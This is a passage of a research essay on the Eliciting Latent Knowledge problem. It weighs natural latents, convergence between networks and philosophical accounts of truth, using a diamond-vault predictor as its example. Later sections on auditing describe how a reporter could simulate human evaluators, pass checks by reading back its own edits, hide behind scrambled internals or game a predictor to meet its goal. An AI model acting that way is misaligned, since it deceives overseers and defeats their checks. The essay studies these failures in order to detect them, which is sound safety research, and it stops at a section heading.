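Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's hidden variable is sure to be a function of another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must account for the whole connection between the observations, so once we know its value, learning X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. Alice can then guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if hers can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

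The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close. We can find the temperature by measuring any sizeable part of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about the details of one part from the details of a distant part.

Alice's variable must be recoverable from each observation separately because Bob can choose different hidden variables. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Bob could also use X₂, for the same reason. If Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ alone must determine it, and so must X₂ alone.

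The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails is in the majority in each. After seeing one batch, an observer has, on average, only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

Could the variable for a perfect copy be a natural latent? Let X₁ and X₂ be two tests of the stone. Before any test, predictor A's uncertainty about whether the stone is a copy is

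−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

No later observation changes the probability of 0.9, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after either test. A natural latent would leave none, so the copy variable fails completely. It could pass only if the predictor were already certain of the answer, in which case the variable would not distinguish anything.

Predictor C satisfies everything the theorem requires of Bob, because the results of the two tests are independent even without a hidden variable. But nothing in C determines whether the stone is a copy, so meeting the theorem's requirements doesn't guarantee that a predictor can answer that question.

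A and B can disagree even about a machine that almost never fails. If A gives a copy a probability of 0.999, its uncertainty is only 0.011 bits, but B could still give a copy 0.2. A's low uncertainty guarantees only that someone who always guessed "copy" would rarely be wrong by A's own probabilities.

Records from before or during the swap are more useful. Suppose a log of the machine's settings and a power meter reading each showed whether the machine had worked, and had nothing else in common. Whether the machine worked would then be a natural latent over the two records, so the guarantee would cover any two predictors that took in both records, explained the connection between them and assigned them the same probabilities. The difference between copy and original is observable while either record survives. If somebody destroys both records and no other trace remains, the difference becomes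 unobservable, but predictors that keep what they learned can still agree about it. The theorem does not guarantee agreement about a swap that nobody recorded.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

Trained networks might agree more often than the theorems guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell think that minds converge on many of the same concepts in practice. They note that babies can learn a new word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had not already narrowed down what it could mean.

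*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung and colleagues, proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Some of the evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. For each captioned image, the researchers found the examples that the vision model placed nearest to the image and those that the language model placed nearest to the caption, then counted how many were in both sets. More capable models shared more of these neighbours.

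*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured how similar two models would look by chance, by shuffling how their examples were paired. Bigger networks scored higher even when the pairs were random. Wider layers raised the chance scores on some measures, and deeper networks offered more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. Correcting for these effects removed most of the convergence in overall structure. The models still placed the same examples near each other, but at different distances.

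Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity in overall structure still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider the question open.

Some of the similarity comes from the models' shared design rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. The untrained models had seen no data, so learning cannot explain their similarity.

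Researchers also disagree about what the convergence would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical criticism, suggests reading the hypothesis modestly, as the claim that different models may converge on the structure that generates their observations. Read that way, the hypothesis makes no prediction about the perfect copy.

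World models, which forecast the effects of actions, are the systems most like the SmartVault's predictor. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls the question of whether they converge largely unexplored. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) compared three leading world models with the true dynamics of simple simulated systems, such as a pole on a moving cart. None modelled the dynamics faithfully, although two could earn high rewards on the tasks. When the models worked from images of the cart and pole, their forecasts diverged from the true path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. A model can therefore do well at a task even when its variables for visible motion are poor.

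Tools for reading a network can also give different results for the same network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In one case, with about 131,000 features for part of the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features.

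Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information that matters for prediction. The others have little effect individually, and they reflect patterns that appear with every seed but are split into features differently each time. This makes a stable feature for the perfect copy less likely, because such a feature would affect no forecast about the stone.

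Training on observations pushes networks to give the same answers only about things that affect those observations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) depicts images, text and brain activity as projections of a common underlying reality. A projection can lose information. For example, a red ball and a blue ball of the same size cast the same shadow, so two networks trained only on shadows could both predict shadows perfectly and still give different answers about the balls' colours.

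The two networks might also agree about the colours because they share a design and starting assumptions. A hundred predictors built and trained like A might all give a copy 0.9. If training never tests that figure, their agreement is evidence about how they were built, not about the stone.

### Combining predictors or choosing between them

We could settle a disagreement by averaging, which for A and B gives 0.55 for the copy. For an ordinary question we would gradually give more weight to the predictor with the better record, but A and B have identical records, so the starting weights never change. The result then depends on which predictors people happen to have trained. Nine like A and one like B give 0.83. The result also depends on how we average. The geometric mean of A's odds, 9 to 1, and B's, 1 to 4, is 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6. There is no obvious way to include C.

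Averaging is still reasonable for someone who must decide and has no reason to prefer either predictor, as long as both use the same variable. It makes no sense when their divisions cut across each other. A's 0.9 is for a stone that the machine rebuilt and E's 0.62 is for a stone with new carbon, so their average, 0.76, is not the probability for either kind of stone.

Another rule is to trust the simplest predictor. If "simplest" means having the fewest states, the rule picks C, and the question has no answer. If it means having the shortest description, A and B tie, since they differ only in one number. The rule is more helpful against the revised B, which gives 0.9 when copies can crack and 0.2 when they can't. If this exception takes 10 extra bits to describe, and each bit halves a predictor's weight, the revised B gets about a thousandth of the weight of a predictor that uses 0.9 throughout.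 Simplicity therefore supports assuming a shared mechanism.

But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a short word for "sequence in which copies never crack", the exception would take little space to describe. Enough data will eventually outweigh the choice of language when predictors make different forecasts, but equivalent predictors never do, so the choice can decide the answer permanently.

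The most cautious rule is to report only what all the predictors share. This works well for the stones that can crack. Every predictor that fits the data implies that a cracked stone is a copy and that the machine makes copies in at least 4.5% of sequences. For the perfect copy, A and B together give only a range of probabilities, from 0.2 to 0.9. Including every predictor that makes the same forecasts would widen that range to 0 to 1, because we can change A's 0.9 to any other probability without changing any forecast.

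To get a narrower answer, people have to exclude some predictors for reasons other than their forecasts. They might keep only those that assign the machine the same success rate whether or not its copies can crack. Once people have measured the crack rate, all the remaining predictors that have the variable give 0.9. That answer is as reliable as the reason for excluding the others, so anyone who reports the figure should also state the reason.

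Sometimes people only need to know which plan is riskier. If A and B both give routine maintenance a 0.001 probability of replacing the diamond, the plan with the machine is far riskier according to both, whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.2. Someone who wants to keep the original can choose maintenance without deciding which predictor is right. If a third predictor gave maintenance the higher risk, that person would have to ask which assumptions about the two plans led to that result and whether any of them could be tested on other stones.

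## What happens to truth when one model's variables decide it

Predictors A and B forecast everything equally well, but A gives a copy a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.2. We can understand this disagreement in two ways, depending on how we read the latent-variable definition. On the constitutive reading, a predictor's latent variables make the answer true, while on the evidential reading they are only evidence about a fact independent of them.

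A football referee's decision can make one thing true and be only evidence for another. When the referee awards a goal, the goal counts, because the rules give the decision that power. But the decision is only evidence that the scorer was onside, and a replay may later show that the referee was wrong.

People could give a predictor the same power for a particular purpose. Suppose an insurer promises to pay if predictor A assigns a probability above 0.5 that a stone is a copy. The figure of 0.9 then settles whether the insurer owes money. According to the constitutive reading, it also settles whether the stone is a copy.

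### The argument against the constitutive reading

The argument has three premises:

1. Equally good predictors can disagree about whether the stone is a copy.
2. On the constitutive reading, each predictor makes its own answer true.
3. Whether the stone is a copy does not depend on which predictor people trained.

The first two premises imply that the right answer is 0.9 if people trained A and 0.2 if they trained B. That contradicts the third premise, so the constitutive reading fails. If people trained both, the same stone would have two incompatible right answers.

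A and B show that the first premise holds. It would hold even if all existing predictors agreed, because an account of what makes answers true must also cover predictors that people could have built.

The second premise restates the reading, but the probabilities cause a problem. Normally 0.9 would be the probability that the machine rebuilt the diamond. If only the predictor's variables settle whether it did, 0.9 is no longer the probability of anything. If a defender replies that the most probable answer is the true one, the stone would be a copy even on the one run in ten when the machine jams and never touches the diamond.

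The third premise rests on the order of events. Suppose the machine ran on Monday and people finished training the predictor on Friday. A different random seed on Friday might have produced B instead of A, but it could not have changed what the machine did to the diamond on Monday.

On the constitutive reading, the predictor also cannot be wrong about such questions. Its forecasts can still fail, and a reporter can misreport its variables, but the probability it assigns to an undetectable copy is correct whatever the value. Suppose engineers discover that they typed A's 0.9 by accident and had meant to enter 0.09. On this reading, the 0.9 was correct until they changed it, even though they would naturally call it a mistake.

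Retraining also changes the facts. When the engineers correct the figure, the stone goes from probably a copy to probably the original, although nobody has touched it. An AI meant to keep the original safe could then meet its goal by adjusting the predictor and letting the machine take the diamond.

A defender could tie the word "copy" to one saved version of A, so that later retraining makes no difference. People who had trained B would then mean something else by the word, so a team with A and a team with B, looking at the same stone, would not really disagree. But they would think they did, since each would believe that the other was wrong about what happened on Monday.

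### Questions inside a framework

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a more careful defence of the idea that a choice of language can settle such questions. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he argued that people who want to talk about a new kind of thing must first set up a linguistic framework, which consists of new expressions and rules for using them. They can then ask internal questions, which are questions within that framework. In the everyday language of things, we can ask "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" and answer by looking. In the language of numbers, we can ask "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" and answer by logic.

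An external question is whether things or numbers are real at all. Carnap thinks it has no factual answer, because being real means having a place in the system, and the system cannot have a place in itself. That leaves a practical decision about whether to use the language, which people can base on how simple and useful it is.

On this view, someone might treat A's variables as a framework. The question "Is the stone a copy?" would then have an answer within that framework, while whether A's variables match reality would be an external question.

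Carnap's remarks about physics give this reply its best support. Every measurement yields a rational number, so no experiment could force physicists to use irrational coordinates. Physicists use them anyway because without them the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 would have no length, and geometry would become very complicated. A framework can therefore include distinctions that no measurement could detect.

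A realist, who thinks the answer holds independently of any model, can reply that A and B already share a framework. Both have a variable for what the machine did, and both use "copy" the same way. They disagree about an event. One of Carnap's examples of an internal question is whether King Arthur lived, and whether a machine took a diamond apart on Monday is the same sort of question. People should answer it from evidence, and choosing a language does not help.

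The defender can respond by counting the prior as part of the framework. For Carnap, accepting a framework includes accepting rules for testing statements, and a prior is arguably such a rule. A and B would then be two frameworks, and people would choose the more useful one. But A and B forecast equally well and are equally simple, so people would have little basis for choosing except convenience, and the diamond's owner would find B more convenient. Carnap also insists that a language's efficiency is a reason to use it, not evidence that the things it describes are real. Likewise, a prior that people chose for convenience is no evidence about the machine.

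Carnap's account works better for predictor C, which represents only "a stone". Whether to distinguish originals from perfect copies is a practical decision. Someone who buys diamonds for cutting tools may have no use for the distinction, while a museum needs it. But once the museum adopts the distinction, it can't also choose which of its stones are copies.

### Three objects or seven

Hilary Putnam's internal realism applies a similar idea to what exists. As *New Philosophy for a New Millennium* explains, Putnam accepts that reality is separate from our thoughts but denies that it has a single correct description from outside every theory. He holds that the question of which objects the world contains makes sense only within a theory.

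Putnam's best-known example is a tiny world with three individuals, *a*, *b* and *c*. Most people would say it contains three objects. Some Polish logicians hold that any two or more individuals together make up a further object, so they count seven: *a*, *b*, *c*, *a + b*, *a + c*, *b + c* and *a + b + c*. Putnam thinks each count is right for its own way of using "object", and that no further fact makes one of them the real total.

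If the same is true of the stone, 0.9 is right relative to A and 0.2 is right relative to B. The third premise of the argument would then be mistaken, because it assumes there is an answer that doesn't depend on any description. Answers could still be wrong, because once people have decided how to count, the world determines whether they get three or four.

The realist can accept the example and still reject the comparison, because each count translates into terms the other side can accept. Someone who counts three objects can agree that there are seven ways to pick at least one of them, and someone who counts seven can agree that only three have no smaller parts.

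We cannot translate between A and B in this way. If we swap the words "copy" and "original" in B's reports, B gives "copy" 0.8, close to A's 0.9. But B's reports are then wrong about flawed stones, where people can see that the flaw has disappeared and that "copy" is the right word. We could swap the words only for flawless stones, but then "original" would mean "rebuilt by the machine" in exactly the cases nobody can check. This is no better than the patchwork map, which also needed a special rule for those cases.

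### No possible observation, no fact

Verificationists object to the argument at an earlier point, denying that there is any fact about the stone for the predictors to disagree about. The principle behind this, according to the teaching notes *Carnap, “Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology”*, is that a statement says something meaningful about the world only if we can test it by experience, with truths of logic as the one exception.

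The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave an early argument of this kind in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He held that calling something hard means that few other substances will scratch it, and that a hard thing and a soft thing do not differ at all until somebody tests them. He imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, so that nothing ever tests it. Calling this diamond soft, he argued, would be an odd way of speaking but would not be false.

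Verificationism offers a simple explanation of why nobody can find out whether A or B is right, which is that there is nothing to find out. It also fits the mathematics of prediction, since the smallest model that forecasts perfectly has no variable for the difference. But it can't be used to defend the constitutive reading, because the latent-variable definition gives an answer about the copy, and verificationists hold that no such answer exists.

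The realist's reply depends on which observations count. If the only ones that count are those people can still make, a fact can stop being a fact. Suppose a murderer burns the last piece of evidence at noon. It would be a fact at 11:59 that the murderer had killed someone, but no longer a fact at 12:01. It is much more natural to think that the fire destroyed only the evidence.

A less strict verificationist also counts observations that somebody could have made at the time. A camera next to the machine on Monday could have recorded the diamond coming apart, and the machine would have done the same thing with the camera switched off. This verificationist therefore agrees with the realist that there is a fact about whether the machine rebuilt the stone. Peirce moved toward this view in 1905, when he reconsidered the diamond in the cotton and concluded that it really had been hard, even though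 nobody happened to test it.

### The theory at the end of inquiry

Someone could also concede that A has no special authority and give that authority to the best possible theory instead. Peirce's 1878 essay defines truth as the opinion that all investigators are fated to agree on in the end, and the real as what that opinion represents. Under this definition, a single predictor can be wrong, and retraining it doesn't change what is true.

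Peirce considers the objection that some facts of history and some ancient books are lost for ever. He replies that we can't assume any clear question would stay unanswered if people investigated it for long enough. Not long before he wrote, few people would have expected anyone to learn what distant stars are made of.

This optimism is reasonable for most questions, since people keep discovering new kinds of evidence. But it doesn't apply when we have stipulated that no later observation bears on the question. Investigators who start with A's probabilities will stay at 0.9 and those who start with B's will stay at 0.2, however long they investigate. If social pressure or fashion eventually brought them all to 0.9, their agreement would not show what the machine had done.

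Putnam's version starts from an ideal theory rather than from agreement among investigators. In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's summary, Putnam's ideal theory is complete, consistent, correct in everything it implies about observations, and as simple and plausible as we like. Only its objective truth is left open. Putnam argues that we can always match the objects in such a theory with pieces of the world so that all its sentences are true, much as in the permutation argument about the diamond, the egg and the lamp.

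But this works equally well for two ideal theories that differ only about the stone. If the theory that includes "the machine rebuilt it" is consistent, so is the one that includes "the machine left it alone". We can match either theory to the world, so the matching gives us no reason to prefer one.

David Lewis's philosophy suggests a more limited role for the best theory. For Lewis, the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever system best combines simplicity with information about the world, and the system's probabilities must also fit what happens. Suppose the machine has worked on 900 of 1,000 flawed stones. A simple system would probably give it a 0.9 chance of working on flawless stones too, since a different figure would require an exception to the general rule. That gives us a reason to prefer A to B.

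But in Lewis's account, the system summarises particular events that do not depend on it. A chance of 0.9 is compatible with the machine having worked on this stone and with it having failed. The best theory might give the right odds without showing or determining what happened.

### The predictor as a witness

The evidential reading avoids the contradiction by treating A and B as two witnesses to the same event, at least one of whom is unreliable. We can work out how far each would be from the truth. One common measure of error is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a copy and 0 for the original:

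| What happened | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|
| The machine rebuilt the stone | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |
| The machine left the stone alone | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

On the evidential reading, one of these rows gives the actual errors, though nobody can find out which. Retraining A can change its error, but it doesn't affect the stone.

This reading fits Friedl and colleagues' distinction between truthful answers, which match the actual environment, and honest ones, which match the agent's own best guess. In their example, a referee deciding whether a player is offside relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the decision is honest but untruthful, though no one in the same position would have done better.

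A second referee overrules linesmen who are always right, wrongly believing that they take bribes. This decision is also honest and untruthful, but the cause is the referee's false belief about the linesmen. A predictor can fail in either way. It may have the machine's true success rate and still be wrong about this stone through bad luck, or it may have the wrong success rate.

Honest answers are exactly the truthful ones only if the agent can guess correctly. Every observation it might make must single out one value as the most likely in the actual environment, and that value must be wrong with probability zero. Friedl and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to the observations giving the true value a probability of 1.

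The agent must also be capable enough, as measured by regret, which is the expected reward it loses by not following the best policy. If its regret stays below a small number δ however the environment changes, its probabilities are within *k*δ of the correct ones, where *k* is a constant for that environment. The correct probability of the true answer is 1, so the agent gives it at least 1 − *k*δ. When *k*δ is less than one half, the true answer must be the agent's best guess.

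The proof covers almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances and the decision doesn't affect anything else that influences the reward. With a perfect copy, no agent has a basis for guessing correctly, because nothing shows when the machine has failed, and even a success rate of 99.9% would not be enough.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent doesn't misperceive what it observes, that its model has the same variables as the environment, and that a question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. These assumptions set aside two of the main problems with the perfect copy. A predictor may have no variable for the difference, as with C, or people may not know which variable matches their word. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponds to the question.

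When the predictor does have the right variable, we can ask how good a witness it is. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that people know something only if they would not believe it were it false. Demski suggests testing this with conditional probabilities, by checking how closely a reporter's answers go together with the facts. Suppose A's figures are correct and a direct translator reports the more probable answer for 1,000 plans that use the machine and 1,000 that really are maintenance:

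| Type of plan | Answer | Copies | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | "copy" | 900 | 100 |
| Maintenance | "original" | 1 | 999 |

Across all the plans, the reporter's answers are a very good guide to which stones are copies. Within the first row, they don't distinguish copies from the original, because the reporter outputs "copy" for both the 900 successes and the 100 failures. The predictor therefore provides good evidence about which plan puts the diamond at risk, but it can't identify the runs in which the diamond survived.

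The evidential reading leaves open what objective truth is. Demski admits that comparing one agent's beliefs with another's doesn't explain it, but also finds successful prediction inadequate as a definition of truth, because it excludes truths about people and objects beyond one's own observations. In this case, the realist can at least point to something definite, namely what the machine did to the diamond.

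### Asking why things look as they do

Friedl and colleagues restrict their definitions to questions about the values of variables and mention causal structure as a possible extension. Christiano and colleagues had already made causal history central to what a reporter should reveal.

Under this standard, a reporter often doesn't have to decide what something is. It can leave open whether the lookalike chair counts as "the same chair", or whether the strawberry an AI made from nothing is really a strawberry, as long as it doesn't describe either as having an ordinary history.

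For the stone, the question becomes whether it looks like Monday's diamond because it stayed where it was or because a machine built it to match. People can ask this without agreeing on what "original" means, and a reporter doesn't have to explain how the machine works. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it happened by chance" or "something beyond your understanding happened", as long as the reporter does not give the ordinary explanation when it is false.

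The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a simpler version of the same problem. Scientists find that gliders explain why one pattern often follows another. They then want a detector that responds when a glider produced the patterns, but not when a coincidence or some other mechanism did. The patterns look the same either way, so the detector has to identify their cause.

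The standard is limited because it depends on the explanations people already have. That is why Christiano and colleagues reject "he learned it in school" as an explanation when a machine in Bob's brain makes him say "Paris", but accept "randomness" when one makes him say "7". The machine is equally real in both cases. The standard determines which facts a reporter has to reveal, and those it lets the reporter leave out are still true.

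The reporter's omissions can matter. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement so well designed that, five years later, someone who saw it decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks abnormal to that person. The proposed remedy is to consider what the person would have concluded after seeing many other advertisements that seemed equally harmless beforehand. Hardly any of those would lead to paperclips.

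Asking for the causal history also doesn't settle the difference between A and B. It makes clear what "original" means, but A and B still differ on what happened, because A makes it likely that the machine built the stone and B makes it unlikely.

### Three differences without traces

The views so far look more or less plausible depending on the example. Two further cases help to show why.

The first is a past event that has left no traces. Three thousand years ago, a shepherd picked up a pebble and dropped it. Did the shepherd use their right hand? Nobody wrote it down, and wind and rain have moved the pebble. The light that left the scene is now about 3,000 light years away, and nobody can overtake it. Since roughly nine in ten people are right-handed, a good predictor might give "right" a probability of 0.9.

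The other case is absolute velocity. Isaac Newton believed that space exists independently of the things in it, so that every object has a true velocity through space itself. Suppose we add the same constant velocity *u* to everything in the universe. An object whose position at time *t* was xᵢ(t) now has the position

xᵢ′(t) = xᵢ(t) + ut

The distance between any two objects is the same in both universes, because *ut* cancels when we subtract one position from the other. Every acceleration is also the same, because *u* is constant. In Newton's mechanics, forces depend on the relative positions and motions of objects, and they produce accelerations, so both universes obey the same laws. Every instrument also gives the same reading in both, since a reading is the position of a pointer relative to a dial.

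A predictor that stores positions in Newton's space will have a variable for the sun's absolute velocity. One perfect predictor might set it to zero and another to 300 kilometres per second. The table shows what each view implies about the three cases.

| View | Perfect copy | Shepherd's hand | Absolute velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive reading | The predictor decides | The predictor decides | The predictor decides |
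| Carnap | A question for evidence, once people adopt the distinction | A question for evidence | A choice of coordinates |
| Internal realism | Depends on what counts as the same stone | A fact, once the words have a meaning | Depends on the description |
| Verificationism, future observations only | No fact | No fact | No fact |
| Verificationism, past opportunities included | A fact about what the machine did | A fact | No fact |
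| Ideal theory | Gives the odds at most | Gives the odds at most | Can leave velocity out |
| Evidential reading | A fact, and the variable is evidence | A fact, and the variable is evidence | The variable is no evidence, even if there is a fact |
| Causal history | Asks how the stone came to look as it does | Asks which hand lifted the pebble | Has nothing to ask about |

The constitutive reading and the stricter form of verificationism treat all three cases alike. This counts against both, because someone standing near the shepherd could have seen which hand moved, whereas the laws of physics rule out any observation of the sun's absolute velocity.

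Physicists can also remove absolute velocity from Newton's mechanics without changing its predictions. They can state the theory using only relative velocities and accelerations, which requires one less assumption. But if they removed the fact about the shepherd's hand, they would have to describe a pebble picked up by a hand that was neither the left nor the right. Removing the fact about the machine would leave a similar gap between a diamond on Monday morning and a stone on Monday evening, with no history connecting them.

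The evidence behind the predictor's probabilities also differs. The 0.9 for the shepherd comes from people whose hands somebody has watched, and the 0.9 for the machine can come from its record on flawed stones, but no observation bears on the value of *u*. The predictor's figure for the sun's absolute velocity depends only on the coordinates it uses, so a sensible reporter would ask, "Relative to what?" We can translate one predictor into the other by adding *ut* to every position, just as we can translate between the counts of three and seven objects.

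The perfect copy raises one question about a past event and another about the meaning of a word. What the machine did on Monday is a past event, like what the shepherd did, and a predictor can give evidence about it. Whether the result counts as the original diamond is partly for people to decide. Even if they knew for certain that the machine took the diamond apart and rebuilt it from the same atoms, each in its old position, they could still disagree about whether it was the original, and no predictor's variables could show which of them was right.

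## How a person could audit the answers

Predictor A gives a probability of 0.9 that the machine replaced Monday's diamond. People who want to use that answer as evidence need some way to check it, and an audit has to cover three separate claims:

1. The report matches the latent variable.
2. The variable means what the translation map says.
3. The variable is right about the world.

| Claim | How it could fail | What people can observe |
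|---|---|---|
| The report matches the variable | The reporter reads the predictor's estimate of what the guard believes | Every number inside the predictor |
| The variable means what the map says | The variable stands for "somebody sent the start command" | How the variable behaves in checkable cases |
| The variable is right about the world | An engineer typed 0.9 instead of 0.09 | How often the machine works on stones that people can check |

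To check whether the report matches the variable, a person would examine the predictor, which is a computer program. The diamond's history has left no trace, but people can rerun the predictor and save or alter its internal state as often as they like. The hard part is finding the right variable among what may be billions of numbers.

Observation supports the other two claims less strongly. People can study flawed stones to learn what the variable means and how often the machine works, but to apply either result to a perfect copy, they have to assume that flawless stones are no different.

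An auditor who only marks answers right or wrong tests all three claims at once. Two errors can cancel to give a right answer, for instance if the variable wrongly registers "original" and the reporter reads it backwards. When an answer is wrong, the auditor can't tell which claim failed. An audit therefore needs several kinds of check.

### Checkable cases

The simplest check is to test the reporter on cases that people can settle. The auditor runs the machine on stones with visible flaws, keeps the results out of the reporter's training data, and asks the reporter about each stone. If the reporter gives probabilities before the machine runs, about nine in ten of the stones it rates at 0.9 should turn out to be copies. If it gives yes-or-no answers about finished stones, 300 correct answers in a row are good evidence that it errs on fewer than 1% of such stones, because a reporter with a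 1% error rate would answer all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time.

A pass is good evidence that the three claims are consistent for flawed stones. But a human simulator passes too, because a person who sees that the flaw is gone also concludes that the stone is a copy. If the auditor starts with even odds between a direct translator and a human simulator, and both are certain to pass, the odds are still even after 300,000 stones. A check helps only if a bad reporter is more likely to fail it than a good one. If direct translators pass some other check 90% of the time and human simulators pass it 30% of the time, one pass moves even odds to 3 to 1 in favor of the direct translator.

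The auditor can make the comparison harder by deceiving the people who label the data. One team secretly runs the machine on a flawed stone and etches the flaw back onto the copy. The labellers see an ordinary stone and call it the original, but the auditor knows it is a copy. A reporter that simulates the labellers will wrongly call it the original too.

A reporter that simulates the auditor will answer correctly. The Alignment Research Center notes that an AI might spot hidden instruments, or work out from people's past behaviour where they tend to put them. If the AI isn't sure an instrument exists, it can still predict the reading and answer as though people will see that reading.

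Using more careful overseers doesn't remove the problem. In its contest review, the Alignment Research Center considers training a reporter on a series of increasingly careful overseers, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate an overseer somewhat more careful than any in the series. It would then pass every test people could set and still fail wherever that imaginary overseer would be fooled.

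### What feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee

Friedl and colleagues prove that no amount of feedback on an agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if every piece of feedback during training is correct. In their theorem, an evaluator gives an answer 1 point if it matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 points otherwise. The theorem has three premises:

- The evaluator's best guess is right in every training situation.
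- It is wrong in at least one situation outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between all the agents that do as well as possible in training. In other words, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them.

Training may produce an evaluation simulator, an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator is a person, the agent is called a human simulator.

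The proof compares an agent that tries to give the answer most likely to be true with one that tries to match the evaluator. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so both goals lead to the same answers and the same score, and training favours neither. The two goals lead to different answers in the situation outside training where the evaluator is wrong.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly. The agent then has to judge code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. It may have learned to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. In the diamond case, the flawed stones correspond to the training examples, and the perfect copies correspond to the code with subtle bugs.

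The theorem shows that training *may* go wrong but doesn't give a probability. Ordinary feedback could still produce an honest agent if honest agents happen to be easier for the training process to find, but the developers would have no guarantee of it.

A method that uses the network's internal structure may not satisfy the theorem's premises. Suppose developers inspect each trained network and reject any that answers by calculating what the evaluator will think. Two agents that behave identically then have different chances of being kept, so the method no longer treats them the same.

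This doesn't prove that inspection works, because inspection must be able to tell the two agents apart. In response to a related proposal, the Alignment Research Center points out that it may be possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that people can do nothing useful with it except run it. If a scrambled human simulator is still simpler and faster than a direct translator, training may produce one. If inspection cannot recognise it, both agents get the same result, and the theorem applies again.

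Friedl and colleagues defer feedback based on a network's internals to future work. They also assume that the agent and its environment have the same variables, so a method that got around the theorem would still have to determine what the agent's variables mean.

### Changing the variable

The auditor can examine more than behaviour by applying Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use to flawed stones. This means changing the variable inside the predictor and checking whether the forecasts change as the concept implies. Switching the variable for an untouched stone from "original" to "copy" should remove the flaw from the forecast footage but leave the weather outside the same.

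A pass shows that the predictor uses the variable much as people use the word "copy". But a variable that stands for "the stone looks flawless" would also pass. The auditor can tell the two meanings apart by checking an effect of copying unrelated to appearance. If the machine drops the old carbon into a tray when it makes a copy, switching the variable to "copy" should also make the predictor predict carbon in the tray.

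A bad reporter can pass the audit if its own answers determine what the auditor changes. As with Demski's proposal, the reporter could record the change in one small part of the predictor and read it back. The Alignment Research Center considers a rule that makes the smallest change to the predictor needed for the reporter to answer "copy". Changing this one part alters the predictor much less than changing its whole account of the stone, so the rule will change only this part, and the reporter's later answers will be perfectly consistent.

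The auditor can guard against this by watching the predictor's forecast footage instead of asking the reporter more questions. If only the reporter reads the change, the flaw will still appear in the footage. This check doesn't work for a perfect copy, because the footage should be the same under both settings.

### Asking for the causes

The auditor can also ask why the stone is a copy and follow the answer back to events that a person can verify. A chain for the perfect copy might run like this:

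| Step | Can a person verify it? |
|---|---|
| The planned actions switched the machine on | Yes, from the list of actions |
| The machine drew power for two hours | Yes, from the electricity meter |
| The machine's settings were correct | No |
| The machine took the diamond apart and built a copy | No |

If the meter shows no power use, the chain is wrong. If the first two steps check out, the machine ran, but the settings could still have been wrong, because the machine would have drawn the same power either way. The chain shows that A's 0.9 is its estimate that the settings were correct, so the auditor can stop testing the stone and ask where that estimate came from.

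A human simulator can pass the audit by giving the causes a person would expect. It might answer that the stone is the original because the door stayed shut, the guard stayed at the desk and the maintenance finished on time. All three causes could be true, but the answer leaves out the dismantling, and checking them won't reveal it.

The auditor can reduce this risk by starting from the evidence. The machine used power for two hours, so the auditor asks what it was doing. If the answer is "routine cleaning," people can compare the power used with the power used in cleanings they have watched. This comparison can't distinguish cleaning from copying if both use the same amount of power.

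### Nearly identical inputs

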